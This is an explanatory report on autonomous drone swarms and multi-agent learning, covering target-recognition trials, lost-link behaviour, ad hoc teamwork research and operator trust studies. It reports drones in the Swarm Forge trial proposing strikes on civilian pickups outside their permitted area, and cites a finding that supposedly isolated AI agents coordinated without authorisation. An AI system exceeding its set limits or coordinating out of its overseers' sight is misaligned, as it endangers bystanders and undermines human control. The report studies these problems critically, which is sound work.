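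Scout AI's technology chief, Collin Otis, says the system follows defined rules of engagement, but a single strike on a truck cannot confirm that. Michael Horowitz, a professor at the University of Pennsylvania and former Pentagon official, thinks the United States needs to pursue such work to stay competitive, but warns that it is hard to verify that these models behave reliably and securely. Scout AI expects at least another year of development.

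### The white pickups

The Florida test was an early demonstration for Swarm Forge, a Pentagon programme that has since held harder trials. In June 2026 the drones had to tell military vehicles from civilian ones in a realistic scenario. Some proposed attacking civilian white Chevrolet pickups outside the permitted area. Human commanders rejected the proposals, a Pentagon official told Bloomberg's Katrina Manson, whose article appears in Ukrainian as InternetUA's *Bloomberg* (2026). The official did not name the companies involved.

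The official said the software made the mistake because developers had trained it to find white Toyota Hiluxes in a desert, and it reverted to that pattern. Several drones with the same training could all make this mistake, so their agreement would be no more reassuring than that between the two Patriot batteries in 2003.

The episode also weakens the case for relying on a boundary. In the Swedish test, limits set by people largely took the place of human approval, but in the American trial the software proposed targets outside its limits. It is unclear from the accounts whether a separate control would have stopped the drones from flying there. A boundary works as a safeguard only if something enforces it after the recognition software has selected a target.

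The official said the commanders were "on the loop", but also that a commander confirms each target. If the drones could not attack without that confirmation, the commanders were in the loop, and the drones would not have attacked the pickups while a commander delayed or wasn't paying attention.

The pickups also give good reason to doubt that people have become unnecessary. In its study of how the US military has adopted AI, the Carnegie Endowment (2026) found that drones were becoming more autonomous but still needed significant involvement from pilots.

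### When the link fails after launch

Somebody has to decide before launch what a drone will do if it loses contact with its operator.

| Setting | If the attack is still justified | If the situation has changed |
|---|---|---|
| Break off and return | The enemy can defeat the attack with a jammer | The drone spares the target, but flies back with a live munition |
| Circle and wait | The attack may come late, or the battery may run out first | The operator may regain contact and cancel |
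| Continue | The attack survives the jamming | The attack goes ahead and nobody can stop it |

Developers who sell resistance to jamming tend to set their drones to continue the task after losing contact. The Polish technology site Chip.pl reports that each drone running Nemyx does this even if it loses all contact with the operator. Meier says customers show a historic level of trust when they put live warheads on drones outside an operator's direct control. More accurately, they trust that the order was right, because a drone that has lost contact will carry it out whatever the operator learns afterwards.

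The danger of this depends largely on how much time has passed since the order. On a farm in Maryland, Manson watched Auterion demonstrate an attack with chalk in place of explosives. The operator zoomed in on a tank in the lead drone's video, marked five patches of the image, one for each drone, and pressed a button. The drones then controlled themselves for 200 metres. At an assumed 20 metres per second, that takes 10 seconds, long enough for a person walking at 1.4 metres per second to cover 14 metres. In the 320 seconds of the Swedish mission, the same person could walk almost 450 metres.

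A short final approach therefore limits how much can change, though someone could still walk 14 metres and reach a vehicle just before an explosion. For longer missions, a designer could make each approval expire, so that a drone without contact attacks only within, say, 15 seconds of the order and otherwise breaks off. Jamming would then not stop a brief attack, but the enemy could still defeat a longer one by keeping the link jammed.

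The Swedish drone had a working link but did not need it, which is good evidence that its software could complete the task by itself. The flight did not test what happens when contact breaks off halfway through an attack. In a later demonstration for the Swedish Air Force, Scaleout cut a connection, according to Tom's Hardware. A computer in a laboratory in Uppsala went on recognising objects, stored its results and sent them when the connection returned. Such records would help investigators after a bad strike, but they would arrive too late to prevent it.

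### What a successful strike can establish

The developers' strongest argument is that where jamming is routine, a drone that needs a constant link may be of little use, so designers have to plan for losing contact. Scaleout's chief executive, Andreas Hellander, makes that case in TechRadar's *Resilience comes from designing for disconnection, not assuming more connectivity*. A jammed drone without its own guidance can also do harm, because it still has to come down somewhere with its explosive. Smaller crews are another advantage. If three people can do the work of nine, the other six can stay out of reach of enemy fire or do other work.

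Auterion's Meier also wants the time between decision and impact to be shorter than the enemy's reaction time. That time would often be shorter than the supervisor's reaction time too. This is tolerable if the supervisor has looked carefully before ordering the strike, but a later order to stop would be almost useless.

These benefits don't show how often the drones would hit the wrong target, and three successful strikes are too few to establish it. If a system errs in a fraction *p* of attacks, its chance of making *n* attacks without an error is (1 − *p*)^*n*. After *n* attacks without an error, any error rate that would have made that record less than 5% likely is implausible, but all lower rates remain possible.

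| Attacks without an error | Highest plausible error rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Even this overstates what the demonstrations show, because it assumes that each attack resembles combat. Drones cannot mistakenly attack civilians, decoys or friendly troops in a test area that has none, so no number of successes there would show how often they would make such mistakes in combat. The three tanks in Florida were inflatable, and armies use inflatable tanks as decoys, so hitting them in a war might have wasted three drones.

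Civilian vehicles also outnumber military ones in many places, so even accurate software could propose many false targets, as with Patriot's alarms in 2003.

Combat records could supply the missing numbers. Meier told Manson that drones with Auterion's technology had made 6,000 autonomous strikes in Ukraine, flying singly rather than in swarms, and that hundreds of strikes had used automatic target recognition. A representative of Ukraine's armed forces said they could not comment. These counts don't show how many strikes hit the correct target. To estimate an error rate, someone would have to establish what each drone hit, including drones whose video link failed before impact.

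The developers therefore make a much stronger case for guiding a drone to a target a person has just chosen than for letting software choose one. Jamming makes the final approach hard to control remotely, but that alone doesn't require software to select the target. Pasika's drones wait for an operator to identify a target, and Meier says that for now a human commander always checks a target found by Auterion's AI before allowing a strike. He adds that the technology could already work without that check, and that whether to use it that way is a political decision his company will not take part in.

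## Laboratory teams that learn to cooperate with agents nobody controls

Engineers wrote the rules for most of the drone groups described so far, even where those rules might combine badly, as in the V2U's order of attack. Researchers are also building groups whose members learn to cooperate by trial and error, a method called multi-agent reinforcement learning. It interests armies because nobody can script a response to every situation on a battlefield, but it leaves a supervisor without a written plan of which member does which task.

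### How a group learns from one score

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent observes its surroundings, acts, and receives a number called the reward. Training adjusts the agent so that actions followed by high rewards become more likely. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing an action based on what it has observed, and is usually a neural network.

In the cooperative version with several agents, each one observes only part of the world, such as whatever is in range of its camera, and all of them receive the same reward. Training tries to maximise the team's expected return, which is the sum of its rewards over a run:

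*r*₀ + γ*r*₁ + γ²*r*₂ + …

Here *r*₀ is the reward at the first step, *r*₁ at the second, and so on. The discount γ is between 0 and 1, and a value below 1 makes early rewards count more than late ones.

Suppose three simulated drones earn a point for every street that at least one of them has filmed. At first they move at random. In some runs one drone goes east while the other two go west, the team scores well, and training makes those moves more likely. After thousands of runs, one drone may reliably cover the east, although nobody assigned it that area or programmed it to go there. If the researchers trained the team again from a different random start, another drone might cover the east, or all three might fly in a loop.

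There are too many possible plans to find the best one by listing them all. If each drone has five possible moves, the team has 125 combinations at every step and about 10⁵² possible sequences over 25 steps.

A shared reward also does not show which agents earned it. A drone that hovers over the launch site gets the same points as the two that did the work. Researchers therefore often train a second network, the critic, to estimate how well the team should do in a given situation. When the team does better than the estimate, training reinforces the actions it has just taken. The critic can use every agent's observations because they are all available in a simulation. After training, the engineers remove the critic, and each agent acts on its own observations. This arrangement, called centralised training with decentralised execution, suits machines that may lose radio contact with one another.

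### The Army's pursuit games

The US Army Research Laboratory tested whether agents trained this way really cooperate. Barton, Waytowich and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring collaborative emergent behavior in multiagent reinforcement learning*, used a game in which three predators chase one prey across a flat, bounded area. The prey had a 25% higher top speed and 33% greater acceleration than the predators, so a single predator would struggle to catch it. All three predators scored whenever any of them touched the prey.

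The researchers compared predators trained with MADDPG, a leading centralised-critic method at the time, to two kinds that followed fixed rules. "Chasers" headed straight for the prey and ignored one another. "Springs" chased the prey too, but simulated springs linked their movements.

To measure collaboration, the researchers borrowed a technique from ecology called convergent cross mapping. If predator A influences predator B, it should be possible to partly reconstruct A's path from B's alone, and the reconstruction should improve as the recording gets longer. But two predators chasing the same prey will have related paths even if neither responds to the other. During testing, the researchers therefore made one predator swing like a double pendulum, regardless of the prey's movements. Any trace of that motion in the other predators' paths would suggest that they were responding to their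 teammate.

| Predators | Mean score | Influence of the altered teammate |
|---|---|---|
| Chasers | 1.85 | None detectable |
| Springs | 4.29 | Strong |
| Trained with MADDPG | 13.70 | Barely more than for Chasers |

The trained predators scored far better than the rest but showed almost no sign of collaborating. Barton and colleagues concluded that a high score alone does not establish that a team is working together. The paper describes these scores as log-scaled, so their ratios are hard to interpret, but the ranking is clear.

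That conclusion is sound, but the experiment is weaker evidence that the trained predators did not cooperate at all. It used only ten test runs for each kind of predator. The pendulum was also unlike any teammate the trained predators had met, so they may have learned to respond to a normal partner but had no useful response to this one. Later experiments at the laboratory found that agents trained with MADDPG strongly influence one another's actions (Sharma, Zaroukian and colleagues, 2022, *Emergent Behaviors in Multi-Agent Target Acquisition*).

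A supervisor needs to know whether her drones hunt independently or depend on one another. If she recalls one of three independent drones, she loses roughly a third of the effort, but if the drones depend on one another, recalling one may ruin the work of the other two. The score on a successful mission would not show which to expect.

### An evader with an unseen habit

Sharma and colleagues used almost the same game to study the agent being chased. They presented it as a simplified version of target acquisition, in which ground robots try to keep track of a moving robot. They trained three pursuers and one evader together over 100,000 short runs, then stopped training the evader. They then replaced the trained pursuers with Chasers, which head for the evader's current position, and Interceptors, which head for the nearest point where they could cut it off. Both kinds ignore their teammates.

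Each team played 1,000 runs of 1,000 steps.

| Pursuers | Collisions with the evader | Average per run |
|---|---|---|
| 3 Chasers | 144 | 0.1 |
| 2 Chasers, 1 Interceptor | 907 | 0.9 |
| 1 Chaser, 2 Interceptors | 1,109 | 1.1 |
| 3 Interceptors | 1,377 | 1.4 |
| 3 trained pursuers | 99,700 | 99.7 |

The trained pursuers made 72 times as many contacts as the best of the other teams. The comparison does not separate the effect of teamwork from the effects of individual skill and long practice against this particular evader.

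The evader's behaviour is more relevant to safety. Against its training partners it circled widely, at an average radius of about 0.75 to 0.85 in an area that extended 1 unit from the centre on each side. Against the unfamiliar pursuers it made tighter circles, at 0.5 to 0.55, in two distinct patterns. The evader's policy was frozen, so it already contained these responses, but they appeared only when the evader met pursuers that behaved differently.

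The hidden behaviour was useful in this case because it kept the evader from being caught, but another agent's might be harmful. An engineer who had tested the evader only against its usual opponents would not have known about the behaviour. Passing 1,000 tests with familiar partners is therefore weak evidence of how an agent will behave when it first meets an unfamiliar partner.

The researchers also tried to identify the pursuing team from the evader's movements alone. They divided the area into 25 squares and measured how long the evader spent in each. The best of ten standard classifiers identified the correct team out of five in 98.7% of runs. Sharma and colleagues hope that similar methods could help agents recognise enemies and adapt to teammates. The result overstates how well the method would work for that purpose, because each classification used a complete run of 1,000 steps with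 perfect position data, and the team was always one of five known ones. An agent in the field would need an answer early, from incomplete observations, and would have to allow for a team it had never met.

Asher, Basak and colleagues (2022), also from the Army laboratory, reviewed reinforcement learning for military use. They complained that researchers often use the word "coordination" to mean only that a group succeeded. They also warned that current methods do not carry over to goals, capabilities or team members that differ from those in training. They wrote that an agent acting optimally for its old task could cause catastrophic losses if the mission changes.

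### A team drawn partly from strangers

Research on ad hoc teamwork addresses the problem of changing team members. It studies how agents can cooperate with teammates when they have not agreed on their behaviour or trained together beforehand. *A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research* (Mirsky, Carlucho and colleagues, 2022) lists three usual assumptions: the agents cannot coordinate before the task starts, the learning agent cannot change how its teammates behave, and all of them share an objective. Researchers have traditionally trained one agent to join a group of unfamiliar teammates.

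An armed force is more likely to have several machines of its own working beside several of someone else's. Wang, Durugkar and colleagues (2024) formalised this situation in *N-Agent Ad Hoc Teamwork*. Their examples are civilian, such as warehouse robots from two companies lifting a box together, but their funders include the defence company Lockheed Martin and research offices of the US Army and Navy.

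Call the set of agents whose policies the designer can train *C*, for controlled, and the set of all other possible teammates *U*, for uncontrolled. A task needs *M* agents. At the start of each run, a sampling procedure *X* draws a number *N*, then picks *N* agents from *C* and the remaining *M* − *N* from *U*. The designer's problem is:

maximise over θ the expected value of *r*₀ + γ*r*₁ + γ²*r*₂ + …, for teams drawn from *X*(*U*, *C*(θ))

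The symbol θ stands for the adjustable numbers in the controlled agents' networks. It appears only inside *C* because the designer can improve only those agents' policies. The uncontrolled agents affect the score just as much, but the designer cannot change them. If *N* equals *M*, every agent is controlled and the problem is ordinary multi-agent learning. Traditional ad hoc teamwork is the case where *N* is 1.

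"Uncontrolled" has a narrower meaning here than for the patrol in the village. Wang and colleagues assume that the uncontrolled agents share the team's reward and do not work against it. This assumption could fit an allied drone, or one's own drone after it has lost its link. It does not fit bystanders, who don't share the team's goal, or the enemy, who opposes it.

Wang and colleagues use a small game to show why training one good team player and copying it can fail. Three agents each choose 0 or 1, and the team wins if exactly one of them chooses 1. A similar case would be three drones of which exactly one should act as a radio relay. The strangers choose 1 a third of the time.

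The team wins when exactly one of its three agents chooses 1, and each stranger chooses 1 with a probability of 1/3. A single controlled agent with two strangers wins 4/9 of the time whatever it does, so training cannot improve its result. If it chooses 0, exactly one stranger must choose 1, which has a probability of 2 × 1/3 × 2/3 = 4/9. If it chooses 1, both strangers must choose 0, which has a probability of 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9. With two controlled agents and one stranger, two identical copies win at most 4/9 of the time. But if one controlled agent always chooses 1 and the other always chooses 0, the team wins whenever the stranger chooses 0, which is 2/3 of the time.

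When the researchers trained agents on this game, the pair that had learned together won about 65% of rounds, close to the maximum, while the copies won about 30%. Learning to work with unfamiliar agents had not prepared the copies to divide the work among themselves.

### Two safe habits that collide

Unfamiliar agents cause a different problem when each type follows a convention that works perfectly with its own type. For example, when two drones meet head-on in a narrow street, each can swerve to its own right or left.

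| | Drone B swerves right | Drone B swerves left |
|---|---|---|
| **Drone A swerves right** | They pass | They collide |
| **Drone A swerves left** | They collide | They pass |

One company's drones might learn to avoid collisions by swerving right, while another company's learn to swerve left. Each company could test its own drones against one another for a year without a collision, but drones from the two companies would crash the first time they met.

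Neither drone has malfunctioned, and the two habits are equally good. If a fraction *f* of drones swerve left and drones meet at random, a fraction 2*f*(1 − *f*) of meetings end in a collision. That is 18% when 10% of drones swerve left, and 50% when half do.

Now add a drone that can adapt. It may also wait in the middle of the street until the other has gone past. Say that passing is worth 1 point, waiting 0, and a collision −10. If *q* is the probability that the other drone will swerve right, swerving right has an expected value of

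*q* × 1 + (1 − *q*) × (−10) = 11*q* − 10

This is better than waiting only if *q* is above 10/11, or about 91%. The adaptive drone starts with *q* at 50%. Suppose a right-swerving drone seems to lean right in 80% of glimpses, and a left-swerving one in 20%. One glimpse of a lean to the right raises *q* to 80%, so the adaptive drone should still wait. A second, independent glimpse of the same lean raises *q* to 94%, so the adaptive drone can go.

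The adaptive drone is now safe with both companies' products. But if two adaptive drones meet, each waits for the other to show a pattern it can adapt to, so neither moves first and both hover until something else breaks the tie.

A rule that everybody must keep right would avoid these problems, and such a rule is surely the better solution where manufacturers can agree on one. Ad hoc teamwork is for cases where they have not agreed or where a machine from outside the agreement turns up. The Navy's drone boats from rival companies showed how soon such cases can arise.

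### How POAM models its teammates

Wang and colleagues' method, Policy Optimization with Agent Modelling (POAM), trains agents to recognise habits like these from experience.

Each controlled agent has a network called an encoder, which reads everything the agent has observed and done in the run so far and compresses it into a short list of numbers. The list is meant to describe the team it has been placed in. During training, two further networks try to work out from this list alone what each teammate is observing at that moment and what it is doing. The training error is:

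(predicted observations − actual observations)² − log(probability given to the teammates' actual actions)

Better predictions lower the error, so the encoder learns to keep whatever information distinguishes one type of teammate from another. The policy then chooses an action from the current observation and the list. In the narrow street, with training, the list would come to differ between a partner that leans right and one that leans left, and the policy would learn the correct swerve for each.

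The prediction networks need the teammates' real observations and actions to learn from, so they are used only in training. After training, an agent relies on its own observations. POAM also trains its critic on the experience of the uncontrolled teammates, which can already do the task while the controlled agents are still learning it. This markedly improved results in the two tasks where the researchers examined it.

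The agent's model of its teammates improves during a run as the agent sees more of them, so its predictions are poorest at the start. For a team of drones, the first few seconds with an unfamiliar ally may well be the riskiest.

The model gives a supervisor little help, because its list of numbers has no labels and the agent does not report that it expects the newcomer to swerve left. If that expectation is wrong, she will probably find out when the agent acts on it.

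### Scores with familiar and unfamiliar teammates

The researchers tested POAM on a pursuit task and four battles in the video game StarCraft II. In the pursuit task, three predators scored only when at least two of them touched the prey at once. This rule tests cooperation better than the Army's, under which one predator could earn points for all of them. In the StarCraft battles, three to ten allied units fought a larger force controlled by the game, and a perfect score was 20.

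To produce strangers, the researchers trained teams with five standard learning methods. They then checked that the teams really had different habits by mixing them. Four of the methods illustrate the result:

| Training method | 5 against 6, own kind | 5 against 6, mixed | 10 against 11, own kind | 10 against 11, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VDN | 17.2 | 10.6 | 19.9 | 18.1 |
| QMIX | 17.9 | 11.1 | 19.9 | 18.3 |
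| IPPO | 16.7 | 10.4 | 19.0 | 17.6 |
| MAPPO | 18.8 | 9.8 | 19.9 | 17.1 |

In the smaller battle, MAPPO's agents did best with each other and worst in mixed teams. The loss was much smaller in the larger battle, so mixing does not always do serious harm. In a third battle, VDN's agents did better with QMIX's (13.7) than with each other (9.9). The figures are good evidence that incompatible habits can arise, but not of how often they do, because the researchers chose tasks on which mixing mattered and dropped several on which it did not.

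Teams trained by the same method from different random starts also tended to do worse when their members were mixed. A manufacturer that retrains its software could therefore produce drones that work poorly with its earlier ones.

Wang and colleagues compared POAM with three alternatives. The first was the best of the ordinary methods, trained only with teammates using the same method. The second was POAM trained as a single newcomer and then copied. The third, IPPO-NAHT, trained in mixed teams, as POAM did, but did not model its teammates.

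POAM finished ahead in the pursuit task and two of the battles. In the other two battles, 8 against 9 and 10 against 11, the version without the teammate model eventually did about as well. The ordinary methods and the copied newcomer did well on some tasks and poorly on others. The benefit in the larger battles therefore seems to have come mostly from practising in mixed teams, while the teammate model mainly sped up learning. This fits the table, since an agent gains less from recognising its teammates' habits when a mismatch does so little harm.

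Both POAM and the version without the model scored lower with unfamiliar teammates than with teammates from training. POAM kept a significant lead in the same three tasks and a smaller one in the other two. It also generally did better when the researchers trained it with teammates from three learning methods and tested it with teammates from the other two.

The word "unfamiliar" overstates how different these teammates were from the training partners. Most came from the same learning methods, with a different random start. All had learned the same task for the same reward, and none changed its behaviour during the test. A frightened soldier steering a damaged drone by hand would be much harder to predict.

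### Work since 2024

Several later papers have improved on POAM in the same setting. In *Sequence Modeling for N-Agent Ad Hoc Teamwork*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025) replaced the separate policies with one network that chooses actions for all the controlled agents in turn. It did better than a strengthened version of POAM on one StarCraft battle and learned in less than half the time, without explicitly modeling its teammates. But the network uses the observations of every controlled agent, so in the field those machines would have to stay in contact. Jamming would cut off the information it needs, whereas POAM's agents can each keep operating without contact. DARPA has supported this work through an agreement on ad hoc teamwork.

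McAlinden, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked in *Centralized Critics for N-Agent Ad Hoc Teamwork* whether, during training, the critic should see what the uncontrolled teammates observe and do. They illustrate the question with a game in which two controlled agents and four uncontrolled teammates score only if all six choose the same number. In half of the runs, each uncontrolled teammate chooses 0 with a probability of 90%, and in the other half, each chooses 1 with a probability of 75%.

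If the controlled agents choose 0, they score 66% of the time with the first sort of stranger (0.9⁴) and 0.4% with the second (0.25⁴). A critic that does not observe the strangers predicts an average result, so a failure with the second sort counts against choosing 0 even though the strangers caused it. A critic that observes them predicts that failure, so it counts less against the choice. In the worked example, this cuts the variance of the training signal from 0.221 to 0.124. Observing the strangers can instead raise the variance if the agents seldom choose 0, but in the experiments the better-informed critic always did at least as well as the other.

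The same game shows a limit on what training can achieve. Its agents observe only their own past choices, so they can never tell which strangers they have met. Their best strategy is to always choose 0, which scores 33% of the time on average. If they could recognise the strangers and match them, they would score 49% of the time. No critic can close that gap, because the agents need to see their teammates while they act.

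The better-informed critic also needs records of what the unfamiliar agents saw and did. A simulation provides these automatically, but a drone maker would have to get them from a competitor or an ally.

Other recent papers acknowledge that the unfamiliar teammates used in tests are still undemanding. *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)* (2025) notes that these teammates usually follow simple rules or frozen policies, and that their goals never conflict. *Learning When to Cooperate Under Heterogeneous Goals* (2026) says that the vast majority of work gives every teammate the same reward. *Shapley Machine* (2025), which builds on POAM's tests, points out that the total number of agents stays fixed, so an unfamiliar agent can join only by replacing a controlled one. Dodampegama and Sridharan (2025), in *Generic-to-Specific Reasoning and Learning for Scalable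 Ad Hoc Teamwork*, object that leading methods often need large sets of labelled examples, are opaque, and are hard to revise quickly. They propose combining learned predictions with explicit logical rules, and have tested this in a simulated household.

### Language models and people as partners

Agents built on large language models, the technology behind chatbots, can at least explain their habits to one another, but they often fail to. *The Collaboration Gap* (Davidson, Fourney and colleagues, 2025) tested 32 such models on a maze with a six-by-six grid. Two agents each had a map with about half the squares hidden, and together the maps showed the whole maze. The agents had to agree on every move, in whatever words they liked.

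Most models could solve at least part of such a maze alone, even when the information was split between two incomplete maps. Nearly all did worse when they had to cooperate with a copy of themselves. In one conversation between two copies of the same model, the first gave positions as row then column, while the second read them as column then row. This is the same problem as in the narrow street, although here the two agents were identical.

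The better pairs began by agreeing on terms. One strong model opened by defining its coordinates, stating its position and requesting the information it lacked. Much of the gap closed when a stronger model handled the opening exchanges before a weaker one took over. The gap was widest for small models distilled from larger ones (trained to imitate them). This is a reason for caution about designs like Scout AI's, in which a large model hands tasks to smaller ones on vehicles and drones, although Scout AI's smaller models may not be distilled. The 32 models are from 2025 or earlier, so the gap may have narrowed since.

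*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises an August 2026 finding by the research groups METR and Redwood Research that AI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had coordinated without authorisation.

Human partners are harder to prepare for than software. Mirsky and colleagues point out that designers cannot train people and agents together over millions of runs, so an agent has to make its intentions easy to read or pick up unspoken cues. People also change. In the National Academies' example, the aircraft crew took on their software teammate's habits. POAM's teammates all had fixed policies, so its results do not show how it would perform with a partner who was adapting to it.

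### What carries over to the field

These experiments poorly predict how well a learned team would perform in the field. StarCraft doesn't simulate mud, dead batteries or mislabeled objects. A simulated predator is given the correct identity of its prey, but the drones in the Swarm Forge trial proposed attacking civilian pickups.

A bigger difference is that the reward was known in the laboratory. In the StarCraft battles the team earned points for damage, for each enemy killed and for victory. Every enemy was a legitimate target and there was nobody else to hit, so the agents had no chance to learn restraint. A designer could add a penalty for harming bystanders, but would then have to decide how large it should be and simulate bystanders well enough for it to matter. For reconnaissance it is hard even to define a score, since points for filming streets would also reward a drone whose footage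 was too poor to use.

The enemy in these games doesn't try to deceive anyone about who is on which side. POAM infers what its teammates are like from how they behave, which is reasonable if they are all friendly. A hostile drone that copied an ally's movements could exploit this inference, and POAM has no step for deciding whether another machine belongs to the team. Armies would have to identify teammates by other means, such as coded signals, which can also fail, as they did when the Tornado's transponder was silent.

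These games also have no supervisor. Nobody has to understand the division of labour, redirect an agent partway through or recall one, so the scores don't measure how the team would respond if someone did. A learned team with a person on the loop would need separate tests in which that person intervenes at awkward moments.

The test methods are more useful to armies than the scores. The Army's researchers replaced one teammate with a strange agent and watched how the others responded. POAM's developers mixed agents from teams that had each done well on their own. Neither test requires anyone to understand how a neural network works internally, and a military buyer could require both in simulation before putting rival products in the same water or airspace.

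The number of pairings would grow quickly, however. Five suppliers with one software version each make ten pairings. If each supplier has three versions in service at once, there are 15 versions and 105 pairings, and varying the size of the teams would add more combinations. Because retraining can change an agent's habits unintentionally, each update would also count as another unfamiliar agent.

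## What makes operators trust several autonomous machines too much or too little

An operator's trust in a machine can become misplaced without any change on her part, for example when an update changes how software she has learned to rely on behaves. With several machines, she has to keep reassessing how far to trust each one, often from a few brief observations.

### Trust and reliance

Researchers use the word "trust" for both an attitude and reliance. They measure the attitude by asking people how much they trust a machine, and reliance by watching whether people use the machine's output or override it. *Humans and Autonomy* (Barnes, Chen and Hill, 2017), a US Army Research Laboratory report, uses "misuse" for relying too much on an unreliable machine and "disuse" for failing to rely on a reliable one.

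Suppose a drone labels 92% of figures correctly in daylight but only 60% at dusk.

| | Too low for the drone's reliability | Too high for the drone's reliability |
|---|---|---|
| Attitude | In daylight, she believes its labels are mostly wrong | At dusk, she believes it is as accurate as it was at noon |
| Reliance | In daylight, she ignores its labels and studies every picture herself (disuse) | At dusk, she passes on its labels without looking (misuse) |

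How much operators trust a machine can differ from how much they rely on it. An operator who distrusts a drone may still accept its labels because she is too busy to check them, and a questionnaire about trust would not reveal this.

Calibrated trust also requires an operator to judge which of a drone's labels to reject, and not only how many. If the drone labels 24 figures and gets two wrong, an operator who rejects two labels at random accepts 92% of them, which matches the drone's accuracy. But 84% of the time she will reject two correct labels and keep both errors. To reject the two wrong ones, she needs information about individual labels as well as the drone's average accuracy.

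An average is even less useful for a group. Suppose three of four drones label 99% of figures correctly and the fourth, which has a dirty lens, only 71%. The group's average is again 92%. An operator who trusts all four equally on that basis trusts the fourth far too much and the others slightly too little. If each drone labels 25 figures, the group makes eight errors, about seven of them by the drone with the dirty lens. An operator with time for 25 checks would catch about two errors if she spread her checks evenly, and about seven if she checked only that drone.

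### Four drones at four levels of autonomy

In *Teammates Instead of Tools* (2022), Rebensky, Carmody and colleagues tested how much people rely on a group of drones when the drones make more of the decisions. They analysed data from 41 people, each of whom supervised four simulated reconnaissance drones. The drones flew themselves and photographed soldiers along several routes. Participants had to make sure each soldier was correctly labelled as friendly, enemy or neutral, then choose a route without enemies for a convoy. Each participant completed one five-minute mission at each of four levels of autonomy, in varying order.

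| Level | What the software did after it found a soldier | What the participant did |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Nothing more | Chose a label and confirmed it |
| Advice | Suggested a label | Chose a label and confirmed it |
| Consent | Selected a label | Confirmed or changed it |
| Veto | Selected a label and confirmed it | Could review the label and change it afterwards |

At the veto level, the drones chose labels independently, and these stood unless the participant changed them. The participant was therefore on the loop for labels at that level and in the loop at the other three.

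The researchers made the software miss two of the 26 soldiers in each mission and, whenever it supplied labels, mislabel two of the other 24. Participants knew that it was about 90% reliable.

| Level | Targets correct | Workload score | Distress score | Participants who chose a wrong route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | 84.3% | 61.2 | 10.1 | 4 of 41 |
| Advice | 85.0% | 60.8 | 10.6 | 0 of 41 |
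| Consent | 89.1% | 54.0 | 7.4 | 1 of 41 |
| Veto | 88.5% | 52.6 | 8.0 | 2 of 41 |

People did better and felt less strain when the software chose the label. Advice barely helped, because they still had to study each picture and choose a label themselves. The differences between consent and veto in accuracy, workload and distress were not statistically significant, and there were too few wrong routes to conclude much.

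Consent and veto differed more in how well participants caught the software's mistakes. The share of wrong labels that participants left uncorrected rose with the level of autonomy and was highest under veto. Participants also found the fewest soldiers the software had missed under veto. Rebensky and colleagues plausibly suggest that people became complacent, but the screen layout could explain part of the difference. Under veto, the software moved every finished label to a "solved" tab, so participants had to look for errors that they would have been shown under consent.

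Most participants said the veto level helped them scan and monitor the drones, but operators' own reports may be poor evidence of how closely they are watching.

Under veto, participants were at best slightly more accurate than the software would have been alone. The software found 24 of the 26 soldiers and labelled 22 correctly, or 85% of the total. If the 88.5% accuracy under veto is a share of all 26, participants corrected about one of the software's four errors per mission. If it is a share of the 24 that the software found, the software alone would have scored 92%, and supervision made the result worse. The paper does not define the percentage clearly enough to show which reading is right.

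### What happened to trust

Participants' trust ratings did not differ significantly between the four levels. The researchers also counted how often participants took their own photographs and treated this as a behavioural sign of distrust. Participants took the most photographs under advice, but a combined test of the ratings and photographs narrowly missed statistical significance (*p* = 0.06).

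The photographs are also an ambiguous measure. The software missed two soldiers per mission, so a participant who photographed those soldiers was supervising well. At the manual level, people may have been too busy to take more photographs.

The researchers removed six people from the analysis because their trust ratings or numbers of photographs were far from the average. Removing outliers is common, but here it probably discarded some of the people who trusted the drones far too much or too little.

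Wording may also have affected trust. At the advice level, participants were told that a drone "thinks" a soldier is an enemy, and at the consent level that it had "marked" the soldier as one. Many participants second-guessed themselves after a wrong suggestion at the advice level and described consent as more accurate, although the software was equally accurate at both levels. Participants rated advice the least effective level, at 3.3 out of 5, although it was the only level at which nobody chose a wrong route. The experiment can't isolate the effect of the wording, because the two levels also required different actions.

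Rebensky and colleagues cite a 2004 experiment in which heavy workload led people to use automation even when they trusted it little. If the same happens in combat, a commander could not prevent misuse just by warning soldiers that a machine is unreliable, because they would also need time to check it.

The study provides little evidence about how people learn which of several machines to trust. The researchers moved the errors from drone to drone between missions so that none was consistently worse. This made the comparison between levels fairer, but participants never had to discover that one drone had a persistent fault, such as a dirty lens.

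### Showing the plan, the reason and the likely outcome

A machine can help an operator find a wrong label or a bad plan by displaying more about what it is doing. Researchers at the Army laboratory developed the situation-awareness-based agent transparency (SAT) model to specify what the machine should display. Situation awareness means perceiving what is happening, understanding it and anticipating what comes next, and the model has a level of information for each.

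Suppose one of the patrol leader's drones leaves its planned path over the village. At level 1, her tablet shows the drone's current action and plan, such as "moving to the east side of the house". Level 2 adds the drone's reasoning, such as "smoke is hiding the north wall". Level 3 adds the predicted outcome and its uncertainty, such as "door in view in 20 seconds, 70% likely".

Each level lets her check something different. If she knows that another unit is about to fire at the east side, the plan alone is enough for her to object. If she can see that the smoke has cleared, she can tell that the drone's reason no longer holds. The prediction helps her decide whether to wait for the new view or send another drone.

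### The IMPACT experiments

The Army laboratory tested the model with IMPACT, a US military project in which one operator defends a coastal base with uncrewed aircraft, ground vehicles and boats. The operator calls a "play", such as investigating suspicious activity on the shore. A software agent then chooses the vehicles and their routes, and the operator can accept its plan, adjust it or choose another.

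In the first experiment, which Barnes and colleagues summarise, Mercado's team gave each participant 24 scenarios in a simplified version of IMPACT. Each scenario offered two plans, and the agent always ranked plan A above plan B. Alerts during the scenario supported A 63% of the time and B 37%. A participant could therefore be right or wrong to accept A, and right or wrong to reject it.

| | The agent's plan was better (5 in 8) | The other plan was better (3 in 8) |
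|---|---|---|
| Participant chose the agent's plan | Correct acceptance | Misuse |
| Participant chose the other plan | Disuse | Correct rejection |

Someone who always accepted the agent's plan would have been right 63% of the time without reading anything, but would have made no correct rejections at all. A single accuracy score can hide this, so the researchers had to examine both kinds of error. (The same four outcomes apply when a person reviews targets that software has proposed.)

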